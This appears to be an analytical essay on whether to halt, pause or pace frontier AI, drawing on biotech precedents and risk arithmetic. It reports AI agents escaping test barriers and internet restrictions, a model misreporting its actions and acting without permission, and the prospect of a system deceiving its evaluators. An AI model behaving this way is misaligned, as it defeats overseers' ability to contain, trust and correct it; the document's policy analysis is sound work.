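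In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected on similar grounds to an earlier version of Hansen and Tickner's review, arguing that it uses questionable criteria to label very uncertain risks as "real". Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Their review is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of proven false alarms. Their broader claim, that false alarms are few compared with ignored warnings, needs a fair sample of both. They published the review in a European Environment Agency collection in which only five of 34 case studies describe precautionary action, so its readers will mostly read about disasters that followed inaction.

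### What made some halts workable

Differences among the four cases help explain why the 1974 moratorium went smoothly while the others have been harder or remain untested.

| Case | What people stopped or delayed | Who could do the work | Condition for ending | Other routes to the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two types of experiment | A small field, mostly with one funder | Better knowledge of the hazards, or a way to contain them | Other DNA research; animal insulin |
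| Gain-of-function | Experiments on three kinds of virus | Specialist laboratories in several countries | A new government policy | Monitoring of natural viruses; safer strains |
| Mirror life | Whole organisms and a few key components | Nobody yet | Compelling evidence of safety | Chemical synthesis |
| Golden Rice | Planting, until regulators approve | Plant breeders in several countries | Separate approval in each country | Supplements and fortified food |

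A halt that covers only a few kinds of experiment limits how much research is lost and lets people agree on what counts as a breach. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research described two types of experiment, so a biologist could tell whether her next one was covered. The gain-of-function pause was instead defined by a possible result, making a virus more dangerous, and officials spent years deciding which projects it should cover.

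A halt is easier to maintain when there are few actors, because each can see what the others are doing, but a shared funder may matter more. The NIH could end a project by refusing to pay for it. In 2014 the American government could do the same with projects that relied on its grants, but not with laboratories funded by other countries or private donors.

If a halt has a good condition for ending, people also know what to work on in the meantime. The biologists knew they needed estimates of the hazard and ways to contain it, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that three working groups assessed the dangers before the Asilomar meeting. Alternatives make waiting tolerable, as animal insulin did, and reduce the reward for breaking the rules.

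None of these features made people's judgments of the danger accurate. The biologists halted their research in an orderly way over a risk that proved minimal, and people could just as easily fail to stop something deadly.

### What precedent cannot show

We would see no pandemic from the 11 projects stopped by the 2014 pause whether all of them were harmless or one would have released a deadly virus. In either case, the record would show the research that the pause delayed but not any pandemic it prevented, so successful precautions tend to look like overreactions.

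The physicists who assessed the RHIC particle accelerator made the opposite error by forgetting that only survivors can look back. Suppose a civilisation carries out ten projects, each with a 10% chance of causing its extinction. It has only a 35% chance of surviving them all (0.9¹⁰), but if it does, its historians will find ten projects and no extinction, just as they would if every project had been perfectly safe. A history of failed predictions of doom is therefore poor evidence about extinction, though it is decent evidence about smaller disasters, which leave witnesses.

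Smaller accidents can partly make up for this. The mishandling of anthrax in 2014 showed that good laboratories make mistakes, even though no pandemic resulted. It also helps to test the mechanism behind a feared harm, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins. People can learn more about a danger from either kind of evidence than from counting past warnings of harms that did not happen.

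The choice of precedent can also decide the argument. Someone who wants AI research to continue will cite recombinant DNA or Golden Rice, while someone who wants it to stop will cite asbestos, where the warnings were right and governments acted too late. A precedent helps only if the new case shares the features that determined how the earlier one turned out.

### Where AI resembles these cases

AI is most like recombinant DNA in how the alarm began. In both cases, researchers warned about their own field when they had evidence for only part of the mechanism they feared. Both fields also promised new medicines, and only a limited number of laboratories could do the most advanced experiments.

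Money from investors and customers pays for most frontier AI, so public agencies cannot stop it by withholding grants. A company that halts its research may lose both investors and customers to a rival. The biologists who were asked to pause their research in 1974 competed mainly for discoveries. Herbert Boyer, one of the eleven who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. If the pause had been proposed a few years later, when fortunes depended on the research, universal compliance would have been less likely.

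A halt on AI research would also lack a target as clear as two types of experiment. The training that makes a model better at designing drugs may also make it better at designing poisons or breaking into computers, and developers often discover an ability only after training. A limit on the size of training runs is easy to state, but size is only a rough guide to danger. Such a limit could halt useful work by accident, as happened with the MERS projects.

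AI is also harder to contain. Weakened bacteria do not try to escape the laboratory, whereas the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got past the barriers around their test. In this respect AI is closer to mirror life. Someone who stole a model or a mirror bacterium could remove its safeguards, and a large enough failure might be impossible to reverse. But scientists warned about mirror life before it existed, when few people had anything to gain from it. Millions of people already use AI, and specialised systems can provide only some of the benefits that supporters expect from more advanced AI.

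Estimates of how many patients would die if superintelligence were delayed deserve less confidence than Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate that the delay of Golden Rice led to the loss of 1.4 million life years. Wesseler and Zilberman had an existing product, a measured disease burden and a trial in which the rice supplied children with vitamin A, but their result still depended heavily on when the rice would have been ready. Estimates for superintelligence have to assume the product, its effect and the date it would be ready. The true loss from delaying superintelligence could still be far larger.

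The precedents therefore support stopping a specific activity more than they support stopping AI research as a whole. For example, a rule against letting AI systems design and train their successors without human approval would leave most medical uses alone, and developers could say in advance what evidence would end it. But the rule would also require proof to commercial or military rivals that everyone else had stopped, which the biologists of 1974 never had to provide.

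## Judging the proposals to halt or slow frontier AI

Proposals to restrain frontier AI range from a permanent worldwide ban to a few weeks' wait between models. Proponents disagree about how dangerous the research is and whether anything short of stopping it would help.

### What the proposals would stop

The Future of Life Institute published the first widely discussed proposal, an open letter, in March 2023. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no leading laboratory paused. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, complained that the letter missed most of the technical detail and did not explain where a pause was needed, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

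Yudkowsky and Soares called for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) because they think a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence called for a prohibition at least until scientists broadly agreed that the technology was safe and the public strongly supported it. A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft international agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and forbids research that brings superintelligence closer. The draft restricts research because better algorithms can get the same result from fewer chips, which would let developers stay under the size limit.

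In July 2026, 1,178 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international mechanisms that could slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter, which does not call for an immediate slowdown.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that they then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but outlined a law that would slow the most advanced work. Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities.

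The strictest proposal in Congress is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | For how long | What would end it | Moral standard |
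|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The end of the term | Precaution |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms | Indefinitely | No set condition | Either standard, since they think extinction almost certain |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Indefinitely | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Precaution and consent |
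| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Indefinitely | A way to proceed without catastrophic risk | Precaution |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | As needed | Left open | Precaution, by keeping a slowdown possible |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence; other advanced AI | Permanently; temporarily | Nothing; a working department with safety rules | Precaution |
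| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Use of a new model to build a stronger one; models without adequate safeguards | 60 to 90 days; as long as necessary | The end of the wait; meeting the safety standard | Greatest good, by cutting the risk and keeping the benefits |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Progress past agreed levels of capability | As long as necessary | Evidence of sufficient safeguards | Human control before any benefit |

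Most of these proposals name no moral theory, so the one in the last column is inferred from their reasons. OpenAI's reasoning is the most surprising. Altman and Brockman would limit even a perfectly aligned superintelligence, because people might be unable to control something so far beyond their understanding. A utilitarian would want such a system to be as capable as possible, since it would use its abilities to make lives better. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Taken literally, this is a strict precautionary rule under which no cure or amount of wealth could justify losing that control.

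### What the companies have done

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for models it intended to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the company used the time to secure its research systems and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

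OpenAI then cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collects details from the Wall Street Journal's reporting in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI still planned to develop later models from the same base, so the decision delayed a product without ending that line of research.

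Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is continuing smaller research runs. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher safety standard, not a particular incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company wants to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

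Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

The waiting period responds to evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

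### What the law might require

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. The rule would apply to models that are much more capable than earlier ones, and an agency could extend the wait, according to the Japanese news report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026). His proposed law would also require independent testing, access for outside evaluators, and risk assessments before training, internal use, and release. Authorities could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities.

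The wait would slow progress by much less than 90 days. Suppose that a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the old one. During the wait they keep working with the old model, so they fall behind by 18 days' work at the old speed (90 × 0.2). At the new speed they catch up in 15 days (18 ÷ 1.2). The law would give people 90 days to examine the model and delay progress by 15 days. By the same calculation, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay progress by only about two days.

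If the new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would delay research by 45 days. The rule therefore slows research most when AI contributes most to building its successor, which is when Amodei thinks the rule is needed. It would do little about a model that was dangerous for other reasons, such as skill at hacking.

OpenAI's proposal would set limits based on capability. One of its measures is *perplexity*, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of a text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, a logarithmic version of this measure fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that new abilities could appear at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they would be.

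A limit based on this number would be easy to evade. Training after the first stage can make a model more capable without changing its score, and laboratories that test on different texts can't compare their results. OpenAI acknowledges that other evaluations are necessary too. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay does not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that OpenAI called in June for an international organisation that could slow frontier development, but the November essay gives governments no specific role.

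Several bills in Congress are milder than the one from Sanders and Casar. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to cover AI systems that help build new models. None of these bills was law at the start of December 2026.

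### The American government and the race with China

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. He worries about losing America's lead over China and argues that winning the race would help deal with the risks, according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). His administration has opposed even mild rules. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that a state bill requiring public safety plans was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). On 3 December Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, including data centres, and presented it as a way to compete with China, according to WHDH's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

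Congress may become more willing to act. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and take control in January, although Trump could still veto their bills.

Competition from China is a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A year-long halt would use up that lead, and the world would face much the same danger from a different developer, perhaps a less careful one. Competition is a much weaker argument against pacing, because a six-week delay would use up only between an eighth and a quarter of the lead.

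Amodei's argument about Chinese competition doesn't apply to a halt that China joins. In a reply to the November essay, Mowshowitz asks him to state whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. Amodei might still oppose one because of his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

Persuading China to join would be difficult. After the September essay, the state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei supports three bills that would track exported chips, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. OpenAI supports them too, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Such controls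 could give American companies more time to be careful, but they also reinforce the Chinese suspicion that a slowdown is meant to keep China behind. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which is a hopeful sign.

Trump's claim that winning would reduce the risks assumes that the winner can control what it builds. Which country wins matters a great deal if the danger is that a hostile government will misuse AI, but if nobody can control a superintelligence, an American one could be as deadly as a Chinese one.

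### Whether a ban requires mass surveillance

On a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. He once preferred narrow technical rules, but thinks the companies blocked them for so long that only a blunter measure is left. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing the ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) describes the exchange.

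Hodak's objection becomes stronger the longer a ban lasts. The largest training runs now take place in huge data centres, which inspectors can find without watching ordinary people. But suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and better algorithms halve this number every year. After ten years it would need about 98 chips. Inspectors would then have to monitor thousands of ordinary businesses and universities, or governments would have to stop people from improving the algorithms.

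MIRI's draft accepts the second option. A government can close a laboratory, but it can't easily stop a few mathematicians from sharing ideas, and trying could require the intrusive monitoring that Hodak fears. Supporters of a ban could reply that states already restrict some research on nuclear weapons without becoming totalitarian. The comparison only partly helps them, because a bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, whereas AI needs chips that have many harmless uses. A two-year pause on the biggest runs could largely avoid this problem, unlike a ban meant to last for generations.

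### Who gains, and who can check

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger to protect their business. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) quotes the charge in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* but thinks the company's leaders sincerely believe their warnings.

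Companies can believe their warnings and still profit from the rules they propose. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's second essay. It can hire evaluators, undergo government tests and wait 90 days much more easily than a small rival trying to reach the frontier. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Altman has worried that a slowdown could shut out competitors or look like collusion.

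A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress adds to the suspicion, because it was weaker than the law Amodei later outlined in public. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules. Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, which is an improvement if Anthropic's lobbyists ask for the same thing.

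Self-interest cannot explain the whole movement, since Sanders has no shares to sell and his bill would hurt Anthropic far more than Amodei's proposal would. A company's warning may be true even if the company profits from it, but the profit is a good reason to give little weight to the company's own account of its restraint.

It therefore matters that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the six-week delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when training starts. But Anthropic probably did postpone something, because it had already disclosed the delay to investors in October, in a document where false statements carry legal penalties. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic also decides itself which research counts as safety work during its 14-day wait.

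Embedded evaluators could settle such questions. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei promised them desks, badges, company computers and the right to publish unfavourable findings. Infobae also observed in September that this arrangement let others watch Anthropic but did not make it slow down. The November delay partly addresses that criticism, but Mowshowitz doubts that the evaluators have received employee-level access, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. Unless evaluators can see training schedules and records of how each model is used, a rival has no reason to trust the delay or match it.

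### Whether AI risk is a roll of the dice

Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what people do, and he rejects treating it as a fixed number, as expected-value calculations often do. He compares that approach to imagining that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a set chance of disaster. Developers can test for dangerous abilities, study what happens inside a model and hold it back if they find a problem. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He also hopes that a company that competes on safety will push its rivals to do the same, partly because talented people prefer to work for it.

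The point about choices is correct, and it is why delay can be worthwhile at all. But people may be able to reduce a risk without being able to make it small. Suppose the risk is 10%. If careless work causes nine of those ten percentage points, careful developers can reduce the risk to 1%. But if nine of the points come from the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence, the risk is still 9% even with perfect care.

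Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's models, but thinks Amodei asserts without showing that good operation and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable ones. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out. A system that deceived its testers could leave Anthropic confident that it was safe until it was too late.

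A careful company also can't protect the world from a careless one. Suppose five companies each build a superintelligence, with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company is careful and 10% if it is careless, and that these risks are independent. If all five are careful, the total risk is 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). If one is careless, it rises to 13.5%. Amodei's argument therefore depends on his hope that good practices will spread. He concedes that leading the field, which gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals, also speeds up the race.

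He is more convincing on timing. He thinks the 2023 pause made little sense because the models of the time could not act on their own or deceive people in any serious way, so researchers would have learned little about the risks. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, so a delay now would give researchers much more to study. This is a good argument for slowing down, but it also supports a full pause on larger models, because researchers could keep studying the existing ones.

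### How much risk each proposal must remove

An indefinite ban, a conditional pause and pacing would have to reduce risk by very different amounts to justify their delays. The figures in the table are based on pacing delaying AI's medical benefits by three months in total, a pause by two years and a ban by 50 years. They use the earlier estimates of deaths per year of delay, with each death counted equally and future generations left out. Each figure is how many percentage points the proposal would have to take off the risk of extinction to save as many lives as are lost to the delay.

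| Proposal | Pessimistic about AI medicine | Worked example | Optimistic about AI medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, 3 months | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Conditional pause, 2 years | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| Indefinite ban, 50 years | 0.08 | 1.9 | 15.5 |

Pacing is worthwhile if it removes a small part of the risk, even at the lowest median estimate of 0.38%. In the worked example, a 50-year ban is worthwhile if it removes the 3% risk that the tournament's experts expected, but not if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right. Under optimistic assumptions about medicine, the ban would have to remove more risk than any of the median estimates to be worthwhile.

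### An indefinite ban

A ban would rule out any benefits that only superintelligence can provide, though exemptions like those Hendrycks suggests would preserve much of AI's other benefit. He also said some frontier companies have at most one person working on healthcare, so stopping their largest training runs might not delay medicine as much as their leaders suggest.

The case for each proposal depends on whether anyone can make superintelligence safe in the coming decades. If a few years of research could remove most of the risk, a pause would reduce it nearly as much as a ban and lose far fewer lives. Yudkowsky and Soares think a few years wouldn't be enough. If they are right that extinction is almost certain, both the greatest-good standard and precaution favour a ban, since nobody would live to enjoy the benefits.

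For anyone less certain, the answer depends on how much longer people would live if AI succeeded. The earlier pessimist's corrected risk estimate of 48.5% favors a permanent ban if success would extend the average remaining lifespan to 60 years, because it is above the break-even risk of 33%. It is too low to favor a ban if success would bring 1,400 undiscounted years, because the break-even risk is then 97%.

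Gardiner's precautionary rule also supports a ban only if people regard life without superintelligence as good enough. On the total view, a ban that can end is far easier to defend than a permanent one. The October 2025 statement includes conditions for lifting its prohibition, but the Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence has none, so a later Congress would have to repeal it.

### A conditional pause

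Whether a conditional pause is justified depends on whether safety research would make enough progress during it. In the worked example, a two-year pause has to lower the risk by 0.08 percentage points, which is about one-sixtieth of a 5% risk but a fifth of a 0.38% risk. If superintelligence would save everyone who now dies, as in Bostrom's extreme case, the pause would have to lower the risk by about 1.6 points, or nearly a third of a 5% risk.

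Those figures assume that everyone pauses. A pause by one country can be harder to justify than a treaty, because it could give the lead to a riskier developer. Suppose the risk is 5% for the leading developers, and a pause has a 30% chance of giving the lead to someone whose risk is 10%. For the pause to save lives overall, the paused developers would have to reduce their own risk to about 2.7%, compared with 4.92% if everyone took part.

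Sanders and Casar would end their pause when a new department is running and has written its rules. The length of the pause would then depend on administrative progress, which could be slow even if the research went well, or could finish before anyone understood the danger. OpenAI suggests that the first condition should concern *monitorability*, which means whether people can still tell what a model is doing. This would give researchers a problem to solve, but the condition needs an agreed test and an independent judge, and OpenAI has proposed neither.

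Steel's version of precaution would support such a pause if milder measures were unlikely to work, since a two-year delay would not itself risk a catastrophe under most definitions of catastrophe. People who require public consent would also need to know what voters think of this specific pause.

### Pacing

Pacing is the easiest of the three proposals to justify over continuing at full speed. It gives up few benefits, it resembles the narrow rules that worked for recombinant DNA, and it is closest to what most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll preferred. A country could probably adopt it without losing its lead.

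The case for pacing depends on whether Amodei is right that careful developers will see the danger in time and can then reduce it. If he is, a few weeks of extra testing for each model could prevent a catastrophe with very little lost progress. If Mowshowitz is right that care is not enough, pacing would mostly postpone the catastrophe by a few months. A strict precautionary rule would reject pacing in either case, because the research continues.

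A utilitarian who accepts pacing may also have to accept a longer pause. In the worked example, extending the delay from three months to two years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by another 0.07 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the danger is about 5%, and that two years of research would help even slightly, should therefore prefer the pause, provided that rivals join it. Their best reason to settle for pacing is the difficulty of getting everyone to stop, not the lives lost during a longer delay.

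Pacing could also lead to a pause when one is needed. If 90 days of testing showed that a model deceived its evaluators, Amodei's law would let an agency extend the wait or block the model. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait leaves that decision to Anthropic.
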